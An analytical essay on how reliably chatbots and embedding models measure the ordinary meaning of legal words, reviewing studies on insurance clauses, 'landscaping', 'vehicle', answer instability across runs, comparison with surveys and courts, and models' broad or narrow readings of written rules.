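Averaging over many models doesn't help if the same arbitrary choice affects all of them. After Hurricane Katrina, policyholders argued that the flood exclusion in their insurance did not apply to water from levees that had failed through human negligence. The Fifth Circuit held that "flood" meant any flood, whatever its cause. Arbel and Hoffman tested this without asking a chatbot anything. They used ten embedding models, which turn a passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that related passages get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

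d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine distance between two vectors is zero when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. Arbel and Hoffman measured the distance from the exclusion clause to phrases for natural and man-made causes of flooding. They added "police" and "tears of joy" as checks, expecting both to be far from the clause. The natural and man-made causes were mixed together, which they took as support for the court.

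Grimmelmann and colleagues kept the models and phrases and varied two choices in the code. The first was the point from which to measure direction. Two stars can look close together from Earth and far apart from somewhere else, and in the same way two phrases can be close when measured from a neutral point but not when measured from the insurance clause. The second was the scaling. Arbel and Hoffman had stretched each model's results to run from 0 to 1:

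d′ = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

This lets an outlier such as "tears of joy" set the scale for everything else. Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest using the distance between the clause and "flood" as the unit instead.

Changing the scaling alone made the result inconclusive. Changing the point of measurement alone made it fail the check with the unrelated phrases. Changing both separated the natural causes from the man-made ones, which reverses the original finding. (Their caption says that this last chart supports the Fifth Circuit. That seems to be a slip, since the court held that the cause was irrelevant.)

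Arbel and Hoffman knew that results from this method were fragile and used ten models to make them more stable, but the settings applied to all ten. The experiment also differs from what judges have done so far, and it isn't obvious that closeness between vectors measures what a clause excludes. The clause was closer to "fire" than to "police", but Arbel and Hoffman warn against concluding that the policy excludes fire damage.

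Other figures in the case studies are easy to misread. Asked about a burglary policy, GPT-4 wrote that policyholders were 90 per cent likely to expect cover for a proven break-in by an outsider. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that the text "90%" had a token probability of about 0.54. Neither number measures the share of policyholders who would expect cover. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 fill in a rating out of 100 with nothing to rate, and almost half the time it produced 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60. If the models in the loan case also tended to produce certain numbers, their average of 41 partly reflects that tendency.

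### How a first answer steers the second

Grimmelmann and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-3.5 Judge Newsom's two questions from *Snell*, first what "landscaping" means and then whether installing the trampoline counts as landscaping. Newsom got a "yes" to the second question, but this time the answer was that the job is not typically considered landscaping. The definitions of "landscaping" given before the two answers were very similar.

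Because the questions came in one chat, the first answer was part of the input to the second. Grimmelmann and colleagues worked out how small differences in GPT-3.5's definition changed the odds of "yes" against "no" on the trampoline:

| Wording of the definition | Change in the odds of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Examples end with "or other elements" instead of "or other features" | Up 71% |
| Examples include two man-made features, such as fences or paths | Up 40% |
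| Examples begin with "such as" instead of "including" or "for example" | Up 33% |
| Contains the phrase "ordinary meaning" | Down 30% |

The two transcripts fit this pattern. Newsom's definition introduced its examples with "such as", listed paths, fences and water features, and ended with "other elements". The definition in the rerun contained "ordinary meaning" and ended with "other features". If the three upward effects multiplied, they would roughly triple the odds of a "yes", but they may not combine that way.

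One of these effects is reasonable, because a definition that lists fences and paths is broader than one that lists only plants, and a trampoline fits it better. But "such as" and "including" mean the same thing in this sentence, and the choice between them was random.

The words a model has already written can commit it to an answer before it has given any argument. This is a little like premature closure, but a hasty judge has usually seen something in the case that suggested the answer, whereas a random choice between synonyms can be enough to settle a model's. Two copies of the same model can also give opposite answers to the same pair of questions, even though their odds of giving each answer are the same.

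Running the exchange many times shows how often the model gives each answer. Over 1,000 runs of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with Newsom's wording, the answer on the trampoline was "yes" in 12.4 per cent, "no" in 7.8 per cent and non-committal in 79.8 per cent. If the ChatGPT version he used behaved similarly, his "yes" was an unusual result, and the model's default was closer to "it depends". That is a sensible answer in a borderline case, but a single query could not show that it was the usual one. Casual wording, beginning "whats landscaping mean?", raised "no" to 42.4 per cent and lowered "yes" to 6.6 per cent.

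### Thirty chats and 30,000 answers

Newsom got steadier results in *Deleon*, the robbery case in which Judge Rosenbaum wrote the court's opinion. He reasoned that wildly different answers would suggest low confidence, and he found none in his thirty chats about "physically restrained". ChatGPT's answers varied in length by a sentence or two, and Claude's varied in the number of examples. All twenty answers from these two models mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini sometimes left those phrases out but gave examples such as holding and tying.

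The answers were steady partly because the test used separate chats, which kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, and asked the models only for a definition. In *Snell* the definitions were also stable, and the reversal came when the model applied its definition to the trampoline.

Small differences between definitions could still matter to a judge who applies them. The Claude answers that mentioned blocking someone's path would cover a robber standing in the doorway, while one that listed only holding, handcuffs and straps probably wouldn't. One of Newsom's clerks also asked an OpenAI model at temperature zero, and the reply distinguished physical measures from "verbal commands or psychological tactics". That distinction is directly relevant to a robber who points a gun and gives orders, but none of ChatGPT's ten answers included it. Ten chats are also too few to find rarer answers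 reliably, since a reading that appears in one chat out of twenty has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in ten.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested the effect of chance on a much larger scale. They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed because the models had almost certainly seen the real opinions. They then asked three models to reason step by step and say which party should win. Each model received the identical text of each case 20 times at temperature zero, for 30,000 answers in all.

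Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers do not all name the same winner. In versions from late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent.

Setting the temperature to zero should have removed chance, but different servers may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer this as a possible cause, because they can't inspect the companies' systems. A tiny numerical difference could make the model choose a different word when two are almost equally likely. A one-word answer has only one point where this could happen, but a long legal analysis has hundreds, and each changed word becomes input to the rest, as in *Snell*. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only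 that the model had weighed the arguments differently on different runs.

The models would seem steadier to a judge who asked once than these percentages suggest. A question counts as unstable whether its answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, and GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions just short of unanimity. The cases were also deliberately hard. As Purushothama and colleagues point out, the test asks who should win a whole case, with no special emphasis on questions of language. Every prompt also contained both sides' arguments, so the answers are not default readings in the strict sense.

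The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, but they agreed with one another about the winner 70 to 79 per cent of the time, and with the courts only 46 to 54 per cent. Similar training could explain the agreement among the models. So could the summaries, all of which o1 wrote. If a summary made one side sound stronger, all three models could pick that side because of the summary rather than the law.

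Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1, an early reasoning model, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them (28 per cent). That was probably better than GPT-4o at temperature zero, even though OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, and it fits the later finding that reasoning makes GPT-5 steadier across rewordings. None of the experiments in this section used a model released after 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026. Earlier words still influence later ones, though a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to correct a bad start.

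### Asking again, asking elsewhere and asking in court

Arbel and Hoffman anticipated much of this. They advise judges to repeat a query and compare different companies' models, as lawyers once checked Westlaw against Lexis. They also suggest having the model write competing versions of the question, so that the judge can see the general trend and publish the full range of answers. They did this for a dispute over Duke Ellington's royalties, asking 20 versions of the question ten times each.

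Repeating a question reduces the effect of chance, and Grimmelmann and colleagues agree that it is necessary. Their 1,000 runs on "landscaping" put each percentage within about three points. But a thousand runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the multiple-choice prenuptial question would have returned mostly As. Comparing it with Claude 3 Sonnet would have made things worse, because a quirk the two models share would have looked like confirmation. New wordings help only if they differ enough, and GPT-4 wrote all 20 Ellington questions from one original, so they could share its slant.

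Grimmelmann and colleagues conclude that each repair tends to move the problem somewhere else. For instance, demanding a one-word answer stops the model from choosing a phrasing but leaves the judge to choose one. They argue that without a reliable measure of performance, nobody can tell whether a repair has improved the method or only hidden its faults. This is a little too pessimistic, because some faults can be detected without an outside standard. If a model keeps choosing the same letter after options A and B are swapped, it has plainly failed. Such tests can at least rule out bad methods.

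Grimmelmann and colleagues would rather have litigants introduce a model's answers as evidence, so that the other side can attack them. A judge who consults a chatbot alone is in effect hiring an expert whom nobody screens for reliability or cross-examines. They compare model answers offered as evidence to trademark surveys, which parties regularly try to discredit and for which experts and courts have developed standards on question order and controls. Arbel and Hoffman also expect parties to fight over prompts and models, at trial and on appeal, so the two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

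Adversarial testing would have worked in these cases. Mark Famiglio's lawyer would only have had to run the newer model. In *Snell*, Newsom published his questions and answers with his opinion, too late for either side to test them in that case. The drawback is cost, because Arbel and Hoffman justify the method by the needs of people who can't afford experts. They could rerun a chatbot query for almost nothing, but finding the scaling choice in the flood case took someone who could read the code.

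## How closely the answers match those of people and courts

Researchers usually test a model's account of ordinary speech against a survey Kevin Tobia published in 2020. He asked people in the United States whether each of 25 objects is a "vehicle", the word in Hart's park rule. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, consider the survey the best existing evidence of that word's meaning, partly because law students and judges gave much the same answers as everyone else.

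Nearly all respondents agreed about trucks (97 per cent said yes) and crutches (5 per cent said yes). They were more divided on helicopters (78 per cent said yes), bicycles (67), wheelchairs (51), canoes (45), toy cars (30) and drones (19). On nine of the 25 objects, more than a quarter of respondents disagreed with the majority.

Engel and McAdams give the number of respondents as 2,835. But all 25 percentages are exact multiples of 1/73 (71/73 for trucks and 49/73 for bicycles, for example), so probably only about 73 people answered this set of questions. If so, the margin of error for bicycles is about 11 percentage points either way, and five respondents said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, so some answers were probably careless.

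Lee and Mouritsen, who favour corpus linguistics, object that the survey leaves out context. Someone can think a bicycle is a vehicle and still doubt that a sign banning vehicles from a park applies to bicycles.

### The majority, the minority and the court

A model can match people by giving the answer most of them give, or by accurately reflecting how many of them disagree. A model that matches people in either way may still not match a court.

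Suppose that in each of 100 insurance disputes, 60 per cent of readers think the policy doesn't cover the loss and 40 per cent think it does. A model that always answers "not covered" agrees with the majority every time, but its users wouldn't learn from it that 40 per cent of readers disagree. A second model that answers "not covered" in 60 chats out of 100 and "covered" in the other 40 reproduces the split exactly, but a judge who asks it once has a 40 per cent chance of getting the minority answer.

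Scoring by agreement favours a model that always gives the majority reading over one that reproduces the split among readers, even when the standard is one reader picked at random. If readers split 60 to 40, the first model agrees with that reader 60 per cent of the time and the second 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

The court may well side with the 40 per cent who answer "covered". Where courts resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, as in Colorado, a minority of that size is decent evidence that the policyholder should win, even though most readers, and the model that matches them, would answer "not covered".

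### Four ways of asking about vehicles

Engel and McAdams wanted the full distribution of answers, so they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, over GPT-4. They worried that GPT-4, the more accurate model, would suppress plausible minority answers. They asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Then they compared the results with Tobia's, using a statistical test in which a low p-value is evidence of a difference.

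| Question to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a vehicle, yes or no? | Always "yes" for 11 objects and always "no" for three | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Always "yes" for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| What percentage of 2,835 people said yes? | Averages near the middle for almost every object | 0.0019 |
| How many said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all"? | Close for likely vehicles, too high for several unlikely ones | 0.2798 |

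On the plain question, the model answered "yes" for the bicycle all 100 times, which matches the majority of respondents but doesn't reflect the third who said no. It also answered "yes" more than 85 per cent of the time for toy cars and drones, which most people don't call vehicles. Asking for a definition first made the answers more extreme, perhaps because a broad definition such as "a machine designed to transport people or goods" leaves little doubt about the answer.

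The last two questions ask what other people believe, so a single answer can describe a disagreement instead of taking a side. Asking about other people's beliefs wasn't enough, because GPT-3.5's percentages were scattered from 0 to 100 and averaged near the middle. The answers improved when the model used a seven-step scale in words, which included "few", "about half of them" and "many". Engel and McAdams think a model trained on language handles such words better than numbers. This fits the earlier finding by Grimmelmann and colleagues that GPT-3.5 produces certain round numbers even when there is nothing to rate.

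Engel and McAdams tried four questions on the same 25 objects and kept the best, so that question still needs a test on a different word. With the belief question, the 100 runs are guesses about one group of speakers, whereas with the plain question they were supposed to stand in for 100 speakers. Engel and McAdams call the method "good enough" for now. Their first lesson is that nobody should rely on a question that hasn't matched human answers well, since three sensible ones failed.

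### Adding the rule, its purpose and its date

Courts interpret words in rules, so Engel and McAdams next gave GPT-3.5 a legal context for the question. When they mentioned a rule against vehicles in the park, its ratings fell for nearly every object. They also tried rules on drunk driving, owners' liability for accidents, longer sentences for violent crimes committed with a vehicle, and a census of vehicles. The ratings depended much more on the object than on the rule, but those for debatable objects changed somewhat from rule to rule. The bicycle's rating ranged from 70 for drunk driving to 82 for the longer sentences, and the stroller's varied by 16 points.

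Engel and McAdams noticed that the two criminal rules tended to raise the ratings, and they found this disturbing because courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. (The bicycle is an exception, since its lowest rating came from the drunk-driving rule.)

Giving the park rule a purpose, such as preventing accidents or saving space, made little difference to any one object's score. The largest shifts among the comparisons the paper highlights were 14 points. The pogo stick, for example, scored 36 when the purpose was to prevent annoyance and 50 when it was to prevent accidents. The paper infers that the public would probably also pay little attention to purpose. That doesn't follow, because it had compared the model with people only on the word by itself.

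They also asked GPT-3.5 how people in the 1950s would have answered, and it rated most objects as less likely to have counted as vehicles then. Bicycles and carriages scored higher, and helicopters and golf carts lower, when they first asked about the general scope of "vehicle" than when they asked directly about each object. We can't survey people in the 1950s to find out which version is better. Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, gets more direct evidence from the period by using an embedding model trained on 1950s American English.

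### What "no significant difference" means

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, reports a closer match than Engel and McAdams did. He assigned realistic demographic profiles to instances of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had them answer in place of Tobia's 2,835 participants. The model's answers did not differ significantly from the human ones (p = 0.915). Kruse packages the method as a bot with a locked prompt and presents it as a practical and accurate alternative to dictionaries and corpus analysis.

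The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of answers came from the same source. A high value means the test found no evidence of a difference. There may be no difference, or the test may be too weak to detect one, as Engel and McAdams acknowledge about their own p-value of 0.2798.

Both studies used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap between two running totals:

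D = max |F_people(x) − F_model(x)|

F(x) is the share of objects that score x per cent or less. With 25 objects on each side, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level only if D is at least 0.40, a gap of ten objects out of 25. In Tobia's survey, 14 of the 25 objects scored above 50 per cent, so a model that put 23 of them above 50 per cent could still show no significant difference from the survey.

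Kruse's p-value of 0.915 is exactly what the test gives for two lists of 25 percentages with a D of 0.16. If that is how he ran it, the number of objects scoring at or below any given percentage never differed by more than four between the lists, which is fairly close. But the test ignores which object got which score. Suppose a model swapped the human scores for trucks and crutches, giving trucks 5 per cent and crutches 97 per cent, and matched the human figure for everything else. The two lists would contain the same numbers, so D would be 0 and p would be 1. A judge therefore can't tell from Kruse's p-value whether GPT-4o came near the human figure of 67 per cent for the bicycle.

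A better test would set a tolerance in advance, say ten points, and check whether the model's figure for each object is that close to the human figure. Tobia's data could hardly support such a test if only 73 people answered, because the human figures would be uncertain by about ten points, and simulating more respondents wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

The answers may also have been in the model's training data. Tobia's article appeared in a leading law review years before GPT-4o, and people have discussed it widely since. Even the number 2,835, which Engel and McAdams put in their question, could point a model to the study. GPT-3.5 evidently hadn't memorised the results, or its percentages would have been closer to them, but GPT-4o might have. Kruse addresses this concern, but the cleanest way to avoid it is to use questions that were unpublished when the model was trained.

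### Rules the models had not seen

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. Across five experiments, they tested 13 models on rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A noisy dog breaks both the wording and the purpose, a well-behaved guide dog breaks only the wording, and a badly behaved pet monkey breaks only the purpose. Readers rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that the person broke the rule.

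In the first experiment, 115 people and four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) judged either published stories or new ones written after the models' training data ended. Wording and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, on the published and new stories alike. Memorising published results cannot explain the effects on the new stories.

Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 in the new, though the researchers had expected the two sets to produce the same results. All four models shifted in the same direction as people. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models responded to a subtle difference that people also noticed. The main finding doesn't depend on this result. The human shift was small and only just significant (p = 0.036), and models with similar training may well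 shift together.

In the second experiment, Nunes and colleagues tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), varying the instructions and reversing the rating scale. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's never fell below 0.775, and the median was about 0.91. The correlations are high partly because wording and purpose agree in half of the stories, which leaves little to dispute. A model could do well on those stories and still be unreliable when wording and purpose conflict, as in the guide dog story.

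In two further experiments, the prompts gave models four seconds to answer or required them to reflect for fifteen seconds. Time requirements like these change people's judgments, but they can't change how long a model spends on a one-token answer. They had no effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Llama. The other models' answers changed in various ways, in some cases as people's do.

The last experiment, from 2026, tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older open model GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. All five responded to both wording and purpose. More reasoning changed little for most of them, though Sonnet 5 gave the wording somewhat less weight as effort rose.

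These experiments also count against what Engel and McAdams inferred about purpose. In the human data that Nunes and colleagues used for the time-limit experiments, going against a rule's purpose raised the share of people who saw a violation by roughly 24 to 39 percentage points. Purpose therefore matters a good deal to the public, and GPT-3.5's answers, which it barely affected, did not reflect that.

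### Where the minority goes

The correlations compare averages, so they can't show whether a model reproduces disagreement among people. If half of a group rates the guide dog 2 and the other half rates it 6, a model that always answers 4 matches the group's average even though nobody in the group gave that answer.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu named this problem "diminished diversity of thought" in 2023. Nunes and colleagues describe the effect as much less variety from asking one model repeatedly than from asking many people. Temperature seemed the likely cause, since researchers had often set it to zero or an arbitrary value. Nunes and colleagues therefore tried ten temperatures for each of the 2024 models and kept the one that best matched the spread of human answers on the published stories.

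The models' ratings varied less than people's. The standard deviation averaged 1.16 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. Gemini and Llama were at about 0.70, which was not significantly below the human figure, but in the time-limit experiment all four models' ratings varied significantly less than people's. Some models gave certain stories the same rating every time.

The 2025 models' answers also varied less than people's. The gap was significant for all four models when each version of the instructions and scales was counted separately, but only for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 when the versions were pooled. Pooling adds variation from the wording of the prompt, so it can make a model look more varied without representing more points of view.

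Temperature sampling can't supply views to which a model gives almost no probability. At temperature 1, a reading with a probability of 0.001 should appear about once in a thousand answers, even if 40 per cent of people hold it. Raising the temperature would make that reading more common, but it would also make silly answers more common. Kruse's method instead uses demographic profiles to try to restore variety, but the same weights still generate every simulated person's answers.

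Losing the minority's reading is closely related to ambiguity collapse, in which a model gives a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones. GPT-4 did the same in the insurance disputes, where it was often nearly certain whether a loss was covered even though people disagreed. A judge would do better to ask a model how many people would disagree than to count how often its own answers differ. The result with the scale in words suggests this can work, but it comes from testing one word on one 2023 model.

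### Matching the court

Scher tested the third target with eight recent cases from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States. He chose GPT-4 Turbo, which became available in 2023, because it couldn't look up the rulings online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 paraphrases of the question in each case, and GPT-4 Turbo answered each with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Scher multiplied each of the five most probable numbers by its token probability and added the results. He treated averages far from both 0 and 100 as a sign of ambiguity.

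| Case and question | Court's majority | Average score | Scher's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero*: is queuing for a security check "authorized attendance" at work? | Ambiguous | 66 | Ambiguous |
| *M&T Farms*: is selling partners' crops "farming activity"? | Ambiguous | 98 | Clear |
| *Trumbull*: does a pistol with 17 rounds accept a "large capacity magazine"? | Ambiguous | 100 | Clear |
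| *Leuthauser*: are airport screeners "law enforcement officers"? | Clear | 32 | Ambiguous |
| *Toledo*: does "charged with" include informal charges? | Clear | 43 | Ambiguous |
| *Gonzales*: does "function or duty" cover only duties that can't be delegated? | Clear | About 100 | Clear |
| *Paulson*: does "on the date of the decedent's death" apply to "receive"? | Clear | Near 100 | Clear |
| *Scheu*: is dragging someone 35 to 40 feet into a cornfield abduction? | Clear | 99 | Clear |

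The model and the court differed in four of the eight cases, and some of the matches are doubtful. In *Paulson*, both found the text clear but read it in opposite ways. In *Buero*, the figure of 66 is an average of answers that clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so the model switched between confident answers as the wording changed rather than consistently finding the question open. Always answering "clear" would have matched the court in five cases.

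Scher concludes that judges can't rely on models to detect ambiguity. His results are a reason for caution, but with eight cases a 50 per cent match is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. He also never asked GPT-4 Turbo whether a text was ambiguous. He asked for the answer and inferred ambiguity from the score, but a word can be ambiguous even when it clearly applies to a particular case. In *Trumbull*, the court found "large" ambiguous because it is a matter of degree. Someone could agree with that and still be sure that 17 rounds is large.

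The courts also relied on more than the disputed words. In *Toledo*, the court consulted the rest of the extradition treaty and similar treaties, while the model received only a question about two words. In *M&T Farms*, the court deferred to the agency that runs federal crop insurance. Neither step measures what ordinary speakers would understand, so a model could report common usage accurately and still differ from these rulings. The judges also disagreed with each other about ambiguity in three of the eight cases.

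Scher adds that people's answers would have formed a bell curve, not clusters at 0, 50 and 100. But he did not survey anyone, and his hundred answers came from giving one model a hundred wordings of the prompt. Their distribution is therefore evidence of the model's sensitivity to wording, not of how opinion is divided.

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, gave 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers the disputed language from 180 real cases in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning. In a typical case, about three-quarters of participants favoured the same reading. The courts had chosen the majority reading in about four cases out of five, so a model that always found that reading would contradict the court in about a fifth of the cases.

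Martínez also asked leading AI models to predict the majority reading. They did about as well as the judges had, even after he allowed for the models' knowledge of the cases. This result is much better evidence than eight rulings of how well models find the majority reading, and it makes a model a plausible check on a judge's intuition. The check is less useful if the model and the judge go wrong in the same cases, because the model will then confirm the judge's mistakes.

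## Which readings models favour when a text is open

If a model's mistakes about ordinary meaning were random, they would help each kind of party about equally often. A model that leaned towards broad readings would instead tend to help the prosecutor under a criminal statute, the policyholder under a clause that grants cover, and the insurer under an exclusion.

The most direct test of which readings models favour uses rules written for AI systems rather than statutes. Some developers train chatbots by a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares responses against written principles, and its judgments guide further training. These principles can be as open to interpretation as any statute. A rule to minimise harm might cover only physical injury, or it might also cover hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and the model applying it has to choose a reading.

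In an example from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, a 2023 model, operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The prompt mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus and a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. When a later prompt mentioned that time had passed, it released them on the grounds that more confinement could do more harm than good.

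### Broad and narrow readings

For their main experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They rewrote each as a plain requirement, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." The responses came from 5,000 real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a collection of about a million. Five open, instruction-tuned models judged whether the responses complied: Gemma 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025.

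The models judged without guidance on interpretation and under 12 strategies borrowed from law. The "broad" strategy resembles purposivism, which reads a rule in light of its aims, and the "narrow" one resembles textualism. The other ten come from the canons of construction, the rules of thumb courts use to read statutes. Under the omitted-case canon, for instance, a court doesn't extend a text to cover something the text leaves out.

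To find a model's default leaning, the researchers compared its answers about the same response without guidance, under the broad strategy and under the narrow strategy. They kept only the conversations in which the broad and narrow answers were opposite, so the unguided answer had to match one of them. They took the matching reading as the default. The model's score is the average across these conversations, counting each broad match as +1 and each narrow match as −1. If the unguided answers matched the broad reading in 150 conversations and the narrow one in 50, the score would be (150 − 50) / 200, or 0.5.

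All five models favoured broad readings on average, some more strongly than others. Their unguided answers agreed least with restrictive strategies such as the omitted-case canon. Broad readings dominated entirely for a rule to "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security" and for one to minimise existential risks to humanity, but most models favoured the narrow reading of a rule to avoid toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm, and of a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

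A simpler explanation for this pattern may be that models answer "complies" whenever they are in doubt. The first two rules require something good, while the other two mostly forbid something bad. A harmless reply about how to cook rice supports life and liberty on a broad reading but not on a narrow one. With a prohibition the effect reverses, because a broad idea of harm is more likely than a narrow one to cover an innocent reply. A model that answered "complies" when in doubt would therefore look broad on the first pair of rules and narrow on the second, without favouring either way of reading. That would be a default of form, like always answering "yes" in the insurance disputes, and the leaning score can't distinguish it from a default of meaning.

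The score also has no human baseline. It compares a model's unguided answer with the same model's version of a broad or narrow reading, so a "broad" default might be how most people would read the rule.

Judge Newsom's two experiments are consistent with the finding that whether models favour a broad or narrow reading depends on the text. ChatGPT read "landscaping" broadly enough to include the trampoline, but the chatbots' definitions of "physically restrained" were narrower than the reading several appeals courts had adopted. A court that wants to know which reading a model favours for a particular phrase would have to test that phrase, and the three-prompt method would take little effort.

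### Precedent and sympathy

Judges can also lean towards a party. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for this with a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They used four versions, varying how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The appeal was based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and earlier researchers had tried the design on federal judges and law students.

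Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students behaved similarly, while the 31 federal judges responded to sympathy but not precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, and none worked. They call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge", meaning that it applies legal rules and ignores the equities of the case. The evidence about human judges is limited, because the 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight for each.

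*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on which state's law applies to a road accident. In the scenario, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, someone offers a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. The versions differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might pick the state where the accident happened, whereas a standard might pick the state most closely connected with the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

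The paper counts any departure from the law as an error, following the earlier study of the judges. It acknowledges that this may be unfair to the judges where the law is a standard, because standards leave room for discretion that they may have been exercising. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Posner and Saran doubt that strict obedience to rules is a clear merit. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran's 2025 paper also argues that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges. Posner made the same point in an April 2026 lecture, covered in University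 of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, when he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models have learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

The comparison with students is suggestive, but it counts against a model only if experienced judges reach better outcomes when they depart from the law, which neither experiment measured. Sympathy can lead a judge to spare a defendant whom the rule would treat unjustly, but also to favour one who is merely likeable.

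For ordinary meaning, the more important limit is that following a clear rule is a different test from reading doubtful words. GPT-5 could score 100 per cent because the researchers knew in advance what the law required, but nobody could write such an answer key for the meaning of "landscaping". A formalist who enforces the ban on vehicles in the park without exceptions still has to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Formalism is also compatible with a lean towards broad readings, since a model could read a prohibition broadly and then apply it without exceptions.

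A model that ignored the parties' stories might still be more consistent than human readers in judging whether a text is ambiguous. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) in which readers' answers to this seemingly neutral question tracked their policy preferences. Posner and Saran's experiments can't confirm that a model would do better, because they tested decisions rather than judgments of ambiguity.

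### How much readers disagree

Several researchers now measure ambiguity by having a number of readers apply a text to particular cases and seeing how far they disagree. He and colleagues use entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of models on the panel that give answer y, here "complies" or "does not comply". If all five models agree, D is 0. If they split four to one, D = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, which an even split would give.

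On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model on the panel dissented in more than half the conversations. On two of those rules, at least one dissented in more than 85 per cent. One requires a response to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures may overstate the disagreement, because one dissenting model is enough to break unanimity. Five coin tosses would be split 94 per cent of the time, but a panel in which four models always agreed and the fifth was much stricter could also be split more than 85 per cent of the time. Both rules are also awkward to apply to everyday chat. A reply about rice doesn't mention universal equality, so each model has to judge whether the omission breaks the rule. Some of the disagreement is probably about that rather than about what equality means.

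Guidance on interpretation reduced disagreement among the models. The researchers took the five rules with the highest entropy and had the whole panel follow one interpretive strategy at a time. Entropy on all five was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Guidance would help less with rules on which the models already mostly agreed.

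Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can increase entropy, although He et al. reason that it can't. Suppose that nine of twelve strategies lead to "complies" and three to "does not comply", for an entropy of 0.81 bits. Permitting only three strategies from each group raises it to 1 bit. Guidance can also make every model agree on a poor reading, so lower entropy is evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

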